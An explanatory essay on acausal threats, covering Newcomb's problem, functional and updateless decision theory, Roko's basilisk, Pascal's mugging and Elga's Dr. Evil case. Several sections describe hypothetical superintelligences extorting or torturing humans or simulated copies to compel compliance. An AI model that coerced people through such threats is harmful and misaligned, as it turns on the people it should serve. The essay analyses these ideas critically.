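# Acausal threats and the probability that the threatening agent exists

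## What an acausal threat is and what it would need to work

An acausal threat is a conditional threat from an agent that can neither contact its target nor physically affect it. The agent might live in the far future, in a region of the universe too distant for any signal to cross, or in another branch of a multiverse. The threat can work only if the target reasons about what such an agent would do and the agent has predicted that reasoning. Some writers call this acausal extortion or acausal blackmail. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and became widely known through an internet forum in 2010. People who have examined it disagree about whether it is a version of Pascal's wager, whether a target who might be a simulated copy has a reason to give in, whether a settled policy of refusal removes the threat, and whether the laws of physics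 limit which threatening agents could exist.

### From an ordinary threat to an acausal one

Suppose a gang threatens to break a shopkeeper's windows unless she pays. The gang is the extorter and the shopkeeper is the target. The gang has sent her a message, it can break the windows, and it can see whether she has paid.

The threat can work without a message. If everyone on the street knows that the gang breaks the windows of people who do not pay, a shopkeeper may pay without ever hearing from the gang, because she believes it will break her windows if she refuses.

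Physical contact is harder to do without. If the gang is on the far side of the universe, it can no longer see whether she pays, so it has to predict her choice from a model of her. It cannot carry off her money, so it has to demand that she do something in her own surroundings that it values. It cannot break her windows, so it has to harm something within its own reach. The usual proposal is a copy of her, a simulated or physical duplicate whose experience she could not tell apart from her own. She then has to wonder whether she is the original shopkeeper or a copy.

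Without causal contact, the threat consists only of two agents, each with a picture of the other, and a correlation between what each would do. The same structure could also support acausal trade, in which the two agents benefit each other, each acting on a prediction of the other. Decades before anyone applied this kind of correlation to threats, decision theorists were arguing about whether it ever gives anyone a reason to act.

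### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The standard test case for decision theories is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time puts the million in box B if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to take both. She then leaves, so the contents are fixed when the agent chooses.

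The main theories all tell the agent to maximise expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, this is an average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

The theories part over the word "if".

A causal decision theorist judges an act only by what it causes. The contents of box B are fixed, so she assigns the same probability p to its being full whichever option she considers. Taking only box B is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so taking both is better whatever p is.

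An evidential decision theorist uses ordinary conditional probabilities in the formula and asks which act would be the best news. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the million is not there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) offers a third reading, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies advanced AI. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The predictor made her forecast by working through a model of the agent, so her forecast and the agent's choice both follow from the same function, although neither causes the other. The paper calls this relation subjunctive dependence. For example, anyone who sees one calculator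 return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure that a second will too, even if the two are on different sides of the universe and their makers discovered arithmetic independently. Two calculators that both happen to be pink do not depend on each other's colour in this way, because if one had been green, the other would still be pink.

Functional and evidential theorists both take one box in Newcomb's problem, but they disagree about correlations like the one in the pink calculator example. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent following the simplest version of evidential theory doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional theorist smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her and its presence doesn't depend on her choice. So an evidential theorist can give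 weight to any distant agent whose behavior her choice is evidence about, while a functional theorist can give weight only to those whose behavior involves some computation of her choice.

In another case relevant to threats, a driver who detects lies with 99 percent accuracy finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift if the traveller will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. A causal or evidential theorist would see nothing to gain by paying once in the city. The driver can tell, and leaves without them. A functional theorist would pay, and therefore gets the lift. Carrying out a threat is like paying the driver. In both cases, the agent takes a loss after the other party has acted, and this makes sense only because that party predicted whether the agent would do it.

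| Theory | Which act does it favour? | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Driver in the desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The one that causes the best outcome | Takes both boxes | Smokes | Would not pay |
| Evidential | The one that would be the best news | Takes one box | Refrains | Would not pay |
| Functional | The best output for the agent's decision procedure, wherever something computes it | Takes one box | Smokes | Pays |

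Updateless decision theory is closely related to functional decision theory. It grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), in which the deciding agent is an algorithm that can read its own source code and has a record of all its memories and sense data. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule that fixes in advance which action it takes given each possible set of observations. The Alignment Forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best policy as the one that does best across a probability distribution over all histories of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred version of functional decision theory also chooses among policies.

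For a causal theorist, a threat from an agent beyond all causal contact gives no reason to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the reasoning with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players are psychological twins in separate rooms, so one twin's cooperation is good evidence of the other's. But neither can affect the other, so the causal probability that the second cooperates if the first does is just the probability that the second cooperates. If an extorter replaces the second twin, the probability of harm is likewise the same whether the target refuses or complies, so she has no reason to comply. The exception is a target who has some credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that she is a copy under the extorter's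 control. The extorter could causally affect such a copy, so even a causal theorist would have to consider the threat, to the extent of that credence.

Decision theorists still disagree about which theory is right. Causal theorists answer that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. They can grant that a sensible person would cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, describes people who take one box in such a case as irrational even though they leave richer. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their agent has to reason about what would follow if a function gave an output it logically cannot give, and that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. They call this the main drawback of their theory compared with the causal one. A committed causal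 theorist can therefore dismiss acausal threats, except those involving copies, without examining their details, but anyone less certain has to consider those details.

### Roko's post and its suppression

The idea became known through LessWrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument there that drew on Yudkowsky's earlier work in decision theory. The forum's wiki entry *Roko's basilisk* reconstructs the argument with two agents. Alice knows the source code of Bob, who lives later than she does. Bob's code has him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Although Bob does not exist yet, Alice's knowledge of his code seems enough to make her pay if she is certain that he will exist.

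Roko put a future superintelligence in Bob's place. He argued that a benevolent superintelligence would want to exist as soon as possible, and might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew of the risks to human survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. It would especially target people who had thought of this argument, since they had a better chance of modelling the superintelligence. Roko offered this as a reason never to build such an AI.

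Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the subject for several years. He later wrote that he had never believed the argument, but had feared that somebody might find a variant that worked and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. The ban drew more attention to the argument. RationalWiki, an outside site, became the main source on the affair, *Slate* magazine ran an article in 2014, and many readers thought that LessWrong's users had accepted an argument that most of them had rejected. The name "basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, refers to the supposed danger of hearing the argument.

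Some people have found the idea distressing. Roko's post mentioned someone at Yudkowsky's institute who had terrible nightmares about it, and Yudkowsky gave preventing nightmares as one reason for deleting the post. Raemon (2023), a LessWrong moderator, writes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that a worried new user turns up about once a month. Explanations seldom satisfy these users, who come back with edge cases that the explanations did not cover. Raemon thinks many of them are in an anxiety loop that further analysis makes worse. He suggests other interests, sleep, exercise, time with friends, a therapist, and a psychiatrist if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent, but says he does not know what works and has not watched anyone go from very worried to not worried. Andrew Critch, a researcher whom Raemon quotes at length, argues that stories about basilisks make people focus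 on one hostile agent, when anyone who takes distant agents seriously should be thinking about a whole society of them and the norms they might share.

### A cleaner case

One of the edge cases, a later scenario from the same forum, is a better test than Roko's original because it lacks two of the original's features. Roko's target can causally affect the extorter, since her donations help bring it into existence, and the extorter is a superintelligence whose reasoning no human could follow in detail.

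An alien in another branch of the quantum multiverse controls an obedient superintelligence. The alien has it simulate other branches, and in one of them finds a person who has thought of exactly this possibility. The alien then plans that if the person does not do X, the superintelligence will run a very large number of copies of her and make them suffer. Since the copies have the same experience as she does, she cannot rule out being one of them.

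The alien leaves the hard task of predicting the target to its superintelligence. The target has to model only the alien, whose mind may be no more powerful than hers, so the usual objection that humans lack the computing power to model a superintelligence seems not to apply. The scenario doesn't specify X, the action the alien wants from her, but one suggestion is that she should help build an AI that serves the alien's values in her branch.

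### The conditions

An acausal threat, such as the alien's, gives its target a reason to comply only if five conditions all hold: the extorter exists, it can model the target, it wants something the target can identify, it gains by carrying out the threat, and the target's choice depends on the other four conditions.

The target cannot learn from any observation whether the extorter exists. She must base her credence on her prior, which is the credence she held before seeing any evidence, and on her general knowledge of what the world contains.

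For an acausal threat to work, the extorter needs to know whether this target would give in to this threat, and the target needs to know enough about the extorter to anticipate it. In Roko's argument, Alice had Bob's complete source code. Real people have nothing comparable, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014, in a statement that *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, that as far as he knew nobody on Earth could set themselves up for such blackmail even if they tried. Raemon adds that vaguely imagining a hypothetical AI does not amount to simulating one. In the alien scenario, an extorter of ordinary intelligence would be easier to model, but the target still knows nothing about its values or history. This obstacle comes from human limits, though. A commenter under Raemon's post accepts that it applies between humans and AIs but expects it to disappear once advanced AIs are reasoning about one another.

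Unlike the shopkeeper, who knows that the gang wants money, the alien's target does not know what X is. If, for all she can tell, the alien wants the opposite of what she guesses, she has nothing to comply with. A defender of the scenario can reply that agents with very different values still tend to want some of the same means, especially influence, so their demands would not be random. This makes some guesses about X better than others, but she still does not know which act in her own branch would serve an alien she has never observed.

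Yudkowsky thought the most obvious obstacle was the extorter's motive. Once the target has refused, punishing her uses up resources and changes nothing, so an extorter that follows causal decision theory would never do it. An extorter that chooses by policy might, if enough targets comply because they foresee that it carries out its threats. This is the same reasoning that leads the functional decision theorist to pay the driver. But even that extorter would do better if targets believed the threat and it then didn't carry it out. Yudkowsky compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player persuades the other to cooperate and then secretly defects. To rule out a bluff, the target would need to know a great deal about the extorter, not just that such an agent is possible.

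The last condition is that the threat must change what the target does. The threat fails if she has never thought of it, was going to do X anyway, or would refuse any threat. In each case the extorter spends its resources and gains nothing, and the argument for refusing as a policy starts from this fact.

Since all five conditions must hold at once, a working threat can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If each had one chance in ten given the others, the threat would have one chance in 100,000. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has a way to measure any of the five probabilities. A low probability is not enough to dismiss the threat, because the harm may be enormous, so the calculation has to include both.

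### The inequality

Let complying cost the target an amount c, and let each possible agent i be able to inflict a harm of size hᵢ. If she complies, her expected loss is c plus the sum of P(harmᵢ if I comply) × hᵢ over all the agents. If she refuses, it is the sum of P(harmᵢ if I refuse) × hᵢ. Complying pays only if refusing has the larger expected loss, that is, if

sum over i of [P(harmᵢ if I refuse) − P(harmᵢ if I comply)] × hᵢ > c

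If the agent's existence doesn't depend on the target's choice, each bracket is the probability that agent i exists times the dependence. The dependence is how much more likely the harm becomes if the target refuses, given that the agent exists. Each possible agent therefore contributes its probability times its dependence times its stakes, where the stakes are the size of the harm. The bracket can't be split this way in Roko's case, because complying also makes the extorter more likely to exist.

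Newcomb's problem fits the same form, with a missed prize in place of the harm. Leaving box A behind costs $1,000, and the stakes are $1,000,000. The predictor certainly exists, so the probability is 1. For an evidential or functional theorist, the dependence is 0.99 minus 0.01, or 0.98, so the left-hand side is $980,000, which exceeds $1,000. For a causal theorist, the dependence is zero, and so is the left-hand side. The stakes are high enough that a predictor who was right just over 50.05 percent of the time would make taking one box the better choice for anyone who counts the correlation.

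The target of an acausal threat can't be certain that the threatening agent exists. Suppose her credence in a single extorter is one in a billion, and that it would certainly harm her if she refused and certainly spare her if she complied. Complying then has the higher expected value if the harm is more than a billion times as bad for her as complying. But someone can propose a harm a trillion times as bad as complying, which exceeds that threshold and takes no more effort to propose than a smaller harm.

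The dependence can also be zero or negative. An agent that would harm her whatever she did adds nothing to the sum and gives her no reason to do X. An agent that would punish her for complying adds a negative term. The sum covers every possible agent, including those nobody has described, so a calculation that includes only the extorter in the story leaves out the other agents, as critics accused Pascal of doing.

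## The view that an acausal threat is Pascal's wager again

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that belief in God is the better bet even for people who think God probably doesn't exist. Some critics think that an acausal threat relies on the same argument, with an unseen extorter in God's place, and that anyone who rejects the wager should refuse to give in to the threat for the same reasons.

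### The wager

Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, that everyone has to bet one way or the other, and that they should choose by comparing the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the best-known version as a decision table. If God exists, a believer gains an eternity of happiness, which counts as infinite utility. The other three outcomes have finite utilities f₁, f₂ and f₃, whose exact sizes do not matter.

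| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Let p be the probability that God exists. The expected utilities are then:

EU(wager for God) = ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞

EU(wager against God) = f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite

Wagering for God is the better choice whether the probability that God exists is one half or one in a trillion. Only someone who sets that probability at exactly zero can avoid this conclusion.

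This version offers a reward. Some interpreters take Pascal to mean that unbelievers face damnation, so they replace f₂ with minus infinity, which adds a threat to the wager.

The infinite payoff also causes a problem for Pascal. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so her expected utility is as high as a believer's. Even a person who ignores the argument has some small chance of ending up a believer, so her expected utility is infinite too. Comparing expected utilities therefore gives no reason to choose belief over either alternative.

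### The mugging

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) gives a version of the wager that needs only finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars. He claims that our world is a simulation and that, unless he is paid, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

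The number 3↑↑↑↑3 is enormous but takes only a few symbols to write. A complexity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description, so a slightly longer description can raise the stakes far more than it lowers the probability. Yudkowsky imagined a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives roughly 3↑↑↑↑3. He would not hand over the five dollars, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why not. He worried that an AI that just multiplied probabilities by utilities would pay.

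*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a reward instead. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

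Pascal's mistake may have been to name one probability for every possible promise. Earlier in the dialogue he had sensibly thought a promise of 20,000 livres much less credible than a promise of 100. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, let him hold on to that defence. Their Pascal says that the chance of the mugger delivering x days of bliss is

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

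The expected gain from any promise is then less than a millionth of a day, however large x is. Pascal also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ. The mugger then introduces a boss, who for every promise of x days supplies 2ˣ more people silently making the same promise. The 2ˣ cancels Pascal's 1/2ˣ, leaving an endless sum whose terms approach a millionth of a day, so the total grows without limit. Pascal doubts that the boss is genuine and divides the total by 1,000 quadrillion, but it still grows without limit.

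He could choose a probability that falls exponentially as x rises, which would keep the sum small. But the mugger points out that he would have no reason to choose it except to keep his wallet. The leverage penalty is one attempt to justify such a choice on independent grounds. It is a prior that makes being in a position to affect N people about N times less probable.

### Why an acausal threat looks the same

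The target of an acausal threat has never observed the extorter. She cannot rule the extorter out, and she takes the threat seriously only because the harm is large enough to make up for the low probability that the extorter exists. She would ignore the same extorter if it threatened her with a stubbed toe. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal compares the ease of raising the stakes to a game of naming the higher number, which the second player always wins.

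In some ways the acausal threat is weaker than the mugging. The mugger stands in the alley and says what he wants and what he will do. The extorter can't communicate with its target, so the target has to work out the demand herself. Hiller and Hasan's mugger jokes that anyone could imagine that the next person they talk to is him, and give that person their wallet in return for an offer he never voices. On the view that acausal threats are Pascal's wager again, the target is like someone who takes that joke seriously.

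The wager, the mugging and the acausal threat each present a single agent, assume a strong dependence, and rely on large stakes to satisfy the earlier inequality. Someone who would refuse the mugger but obey the extorter must therefore identify a relevant difference between them.

### Many gods and many muggers

The best-known reply to Pascal is the many-gods objection, that rival gods with opposite demands are also possible. Diderot wrote in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". The philosopher James Cargile showed that it is easy to come up with endless rivals, since for every real number x, there could be a god who likes contemplating x more than doing anything else. If someone gives any credence to a god who rewards the opposite behavior, both sides of the bet have infinite expected utility.

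Pascal's defenders answer that some gods are more probable than others, and that this can decide which god to wager on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one defender dismisses gods that have no tradition behind them, and others argue that a perfect god is the simplest kind and therefore the most probable. Neither answer does much to support giving in to an acausal extorter, because no long tradition supports belief in one, and an alien that wants X is no simpler than an alien that wants the opposite.

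Hiller and Hasan adapt the objection to finite stakes. While the mugger is making his offer, a stranger points out that someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for declining. Pascal has never considered this, but it seems no less likely to him than the mugger keeping his promise. The mugger's trick was to draw attention to only one of these remote possibilities. Once Pascal pairs each remote benefit of paying with an equally likely benefit of not paying, the two sets cancel, and he only has to consider the ordinary value of his wallet.

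Hiller and Hasan do not apply this to every small probability. When Pascal has a reason to think that one act is riskier than another, he should count the risk, however small. If he drives his car, the emissions are slightly more likely to do harm than good, and no matching possibility cancels that. Similarly, he is more likely to end up unconscious if he stays near the mugger than if he steps back.

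In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader asked why refusing the mugger should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third pointed out that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so this may not be true of him.

Hiller and Hasan go further and argue that the mugger's speech is evidence against his claim. A being with almost unlimited powers would hardly need to ask for a wallet, while an ordinary swindler might well tell such a story. If one such being in a million would tell it, and one ordinary person in a thousand, then hearing it lowers the odds that the mugger has magic powers by a factor of a thousand. The acausal extorter avoids this problem because it says nothing, but this also leaves the target with no testimony to break the symmetry.

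Yudkowsky did not think rival possibilities solve the finite problem. Two infinities are easy to treat as equal, but two finite quantities cancel only if they match exactly. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) illustrates this with a choice between two shops. A mugger warns Pascal that the road to one shop passes a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make some future leader who shops there more rash. The mugger accepts that both stories are possible but says they are not equally plausible, and that with stakes this high the smallest difference decides the matter.

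Hiller and Hasan could answer that the two sides have to balance only given what Pascal knows. One of the stories may be more likely, but if he can't tell which, he has no reason to give either side more weight. Philosophers disagree about whether ignorance justifies equal credences.

### A worked example

Suppose extorter 1 would punish the target for refusing, extorter 2 would punish her for complying, and either punishment would inflict a harm of 10¹⁵ units. She gives a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹² to extorter 1 existing and carrying out its threat, and 10⁻¹² to extorter 2 doing so. These numbers are illustrative.

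| | Harm from extorter 1 | Harm from extorter 2 | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Comply | 0 | 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000 | 1,000 |

Complying reduces the expected harm by 100 units, so it is the better choice only if she loses less than 100 units by complying. If she had left out extorter 2, complying would have seemed to reduce the expected harm by 1,100 units. If the two probabilities had been equal, complying would not have reduced the expected harm at all, whatever the size of the threatened harm.

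With p₁ and p₂ for the two probabilities, h for the harm and c for the cost of complying, she should comply only if

(p₁ − p₂) × h > c

If complying means losing 1 unit, an asymmetry of more than 0.1 percent is enough to favor complying. If the harm is a thousand times larger, at 10¹⁸ units, an asymmetry of just over one part in a million is enough. The larger the harm, the more exactly the two extorters must balance for their threats to cancel.

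A suspicion that the two extorters differ in probability gives the target no reason to comply unless she also has some reason to think a particular one is more probable. Suppose she is sure that one is 10 percent more probable than the other but has no idea which. Complying is then equally likely to be worth 100 units or minus 100, so its expected value is zero. If she is instead 60 percent confident that extorter 1 is the more probable one, complying is worth 20 units on average.

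### Whether shared goals break the symmetry

People who worry about acausal threats have offered such a reason. They argue that nearly all agents, even those with very different values, would want to exist, so an agent is more likely to punish people who did not help to create it than people who did. A small asymmetry is enough. In the example, 11 out of every 21 punishing extorters, weighted by probability, punish refusal, which is a little over 52 percent. That makes complying worth 100 units, whereas an even split would make it worth nothing.

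The argument makes exact symmetry hard to defend, because it would be a strange coincidence if every demand had an equally probable opposite. But an agent can want to exist without being willing to punish, and the probabilities in the example are of agents that carry out their threats. The argument therefore works only if a shared goal makes those probabilities unequal.

Shared goals can also lead to opposite demands. If two possible AIs each want to exist and only one can, helping one hinders the other, and either could punish the target. The argument works better for a demand that most of these agents would share, such as helping to create some powerful agent or other. It works worst for an extorter like the alien in another branch of the multiverse, which already exists and so doesn't need help coming into existence.

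### Whether rival extorters make things worse

Another objection is that rival extorters should not reassure the target. If one will punish her for refusing and another for complying, she may suffer whatever she does.

That is true, and it is consistent with the many-gods objection. With extorter 2 in the example, the expected harm from complying rises from zero to 1,000 units, so she is worse off than with extorter 1 alone. But the advantage of complying falls from 1,100 units to 100, and her choice depends only on that advantage.

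Suppose there is also, with probability 10⁻⁹, an agent that would inflict the same harm whatever she did. This adds a million units of expected harm to both rows of the table. Refusing now has an expected harm of 1,001,100 units and complying has 1,001,000, so the difference is still 100.

In the example, one side has a small advantage. The target is uncertain how large it is and which side has it, but a large enough harm can still make it decisive. She could dispute the probabilities, or accept them and change how she combines them with the harm.

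### Three ways to respond without changing the probabilities

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every such response has a serious drawback. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent, so each seems worth making. The person makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket that had a probability below 10⁻²¹ of giving 10⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ years.

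A theory of value can deal with this case in three ways. A timid theory allows someone, at some point, to refuse any increase in the prize, however large, if it comes with a slight drop in probability. A reckless theory endorses giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas say little about this last option, though they think someone could reasonably become more confident in it because of their arguments.

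The same choice arises for harms. Someone who is reckless about harms would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently many more. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) calls this sort of position fanaticism, the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of extreme disaster is even worse. A target who complies because the threatened harm is so vast reasons this way.

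#### Putting a limit on how bad a harm can be

The target could hold that there is a limit to how bad a harm can be. Past a certain point, a larger harm would then hardly count for more. If the limit were a billion units, extorter 1 alone could never justify a loss above 1.1 × 10⁻¹² × 10⁹, or about a thousandth of a unit. For anyone who maximises expected value, such a limit is the only way to avoid recklessness about harms. It protects the target only if it is low enough, and a limit far above 10¹⁵ units would leave the example almost unchanged.

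Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit especially hard to believe in for suffering, because extra years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad. It also leads to strange preferences. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of misery is already close to the limit, and someone has to choose between these two prospects on the toss of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of misery | 1 hour of happiness |
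| B | 10⁸⁰ years of misery | 1 hour and 1 second of happiness |

This reverses Beckstead and Thomas's example about happy lives. B comes out better than A because the extra misery hardly counts and the extra second of happiness does. The limit was adopted to deal with tiny probabilities, but it determines the ranking here even though every outcome has a probability of one half.

The limit also makes local choices depend on distant events. If the total badness of the world has a limit, and distant galaxies contain enough suffering to bring the world close to it, preventing suffering here would achieve almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about good outcomes, saying it seems absurd that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty could have only trivial value because many wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago. A target who adopts a limit to stop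 worrying about distant extorters might then have to know how much suffering there is in their part of the universe. She can avoid this by limiting only the badness of her own suffering, unless she counts the suffering of distant copies as hers.

Ordinary caution cannot replace a limit, because a cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, which makes a threat more effective. A target who relied only on her attitude to risk to resist a threat of vast but improbable harm would have to be extremely willing to gamble when the outcomes are terrible.

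#### Ignoring very small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes such discounting as protection against Pascal's mugging. A threshold of one in a billion removes both extorters in the worked example from the calculation.

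The result depends on where the threshold lies. If the target ignores probabilities below 1.05 × 10⁻¹², she still counts extorter 1 but ignores extorter 2, the rival possibility that had nearly cancelled extorter 1's threat. Refusing then has an expected harm of 1,100 units and complying has none, so complying seems worth 1,100 units instead of 100.

The result also depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas point out that ten years of happy life can count as one outcome or as a great many slightly different ones, each with a probability below the threshold. By dividing finely enough, someone could ignore almost anything. The mugger in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue makes a similar point about when he might knock Pascal out, since the probability that he does it in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible.

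Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by discounting whole tails of the distribution. The target estimates the probability that things turn out at least as badly as in a given outcome and, if it is below the threshold, uses that outcome only to break ties. This solves the problem of fine division but gives less protection against many extorters. Suppose the threshold is one in a billion and there are a million possible extorters, each with a probability of 10⁻¹², no two of which can exist together. The simple rule ignores them all, but the repaired rule counts them because their combined probability is one in a million.

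Both rules treat probabilities just above and just below the threshold very differently. Someone who follows the repaired rule would prefer a chance of 10⁸⁰ terrible lives just below the threshold to a chance of a single terrible life just above it, even if the probabilities differed by only trillionths of a percent. Beckstead and Thomas do not think anyone can defend this. The repaired rule doesn't eliminate long-shot bets either. With a threshold of 0.00001 and no limit on value, a 0.000011 chance of a big enough prize can still outweigh any sure thing.

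#### Accepting the gamble

The target could instead accept that she should sometimes act on tiny probabilities of vast harms. This may be less foolish than it sounds, because people have poor intuitions about very large numbers, and in real life they suspect a trick when someone offers them an enormous prize.

Reckless preferences conflict with very plausible principles. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible payout adds 1 unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every actual payout is finite. Suppose two people hold separate St Petersburg gambles. Whatever the first person wins, she would rather have the second person's unplayed gamble, yet the two gambles were equally good before either was played. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory leads to such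 conflicts even if it does not use expected utility.

Recklessness also leads back to the original wager. A reckless person prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite gain to any sure thing. An infinite gain is better still, so she must also prefer a tiny chance of that over any sure thing. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that is almost certain that no infinite gain is possible. It could build a finite utopia, but if its members are reckless, they will probably spend nearly all their resources looking for the infinite gain.

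For such a person, the finite harm an extorter threatens matters less than the slightest change in the probability of an infinite outcome. She has no particular reason to obey an alien that threatens a very large number of copies, because some possibility with higher stakes will always matter more. If the alien threatens infinite harm, she also has to consider rivals that threaten infinite harm if she complies, and the calculation no longer gives an answer.

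A target who rejects recklessness may still not be free of it. Suppose she is nearly certain that the badness of harms has a limit, but gives some credence to a theory on which it has none. If she handles her uncertainty about value in the same way as uncertainty about facts, her overall utility function will be a weighted sum:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Each uᵢ is the utility function of one theory and each αᵢ is a positive weight. If any of these utility functions has no limit, the sum has none either, so her preferences must be reckless. The proof assumes that she maximises expected utility and never goes against a preference that all the theories share. She can avoid this conclusion by acting only on the theory she thinks most likely, which means giving up those assumptions.

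### When the comparison applies

The comparison with Pascal holds only if the threat is very improbable. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes use the name for any case with high stakes, although it properly applies only when the probability is also very small. Buying fire insurance, for example, is not a response to a Pascal's mugging, because house fires are common enough to plan for. Some defenders of acausal threats argue that the probability is not very small in their case either, because an extorter that runs enough copies of its target can give her good reason to think she is one of them.

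## The view that copies make the threat real

The argument that a target has good reason to think she is one of the extorter's copies builds on a thought experiment in Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). In it, a man learns that he has a copy and has to decide how likely it is that he is the copy.

### The Dr. Evil case

Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created a copy of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experience matches Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are now reading the message. If Dup acts within ten minutes as Dr. Evil would if he were surrendering, the Force will treat Dup well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

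Elga thinks Dr. Evil can no longer be sure that he is the original. Dr. Evil and the copy both remember growing up as Dr. Evil, and one of them is wrong, so the memory does not show him which one he is. On this view, he can't dismiss the threat by telling himself that he is the original, that nobody can touch him, and that he doesn't care what happens to a copy.

Elga compares him to O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten waking at 1:00. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but this gives him no reason to think it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

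Elga uses such cases to support a principle he calls Indifference, which concerns self-locating beliefs, or beliefs about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. If someone knows that her present state occurs several times in her world and she can't tell the occurrences apart, she should give equal credence to each. Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup should therefore be 1/2, and he should surrender if torture is more than twice as bad for him as surrendering. Less severe torture would be enough if surrendering does Dup no harm, since Dup has no real battlestation to give up. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this, since the Force controls Dup directly.

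### Elga's argument for equal credence

Elga tries to prove Indifference with three cases about a man called Al, who always knows the arrangements in advance.

In Duplication, researchers make a copy of Al while he sleeps. Al and the copy wake the next morning in states that neither can tell apart.

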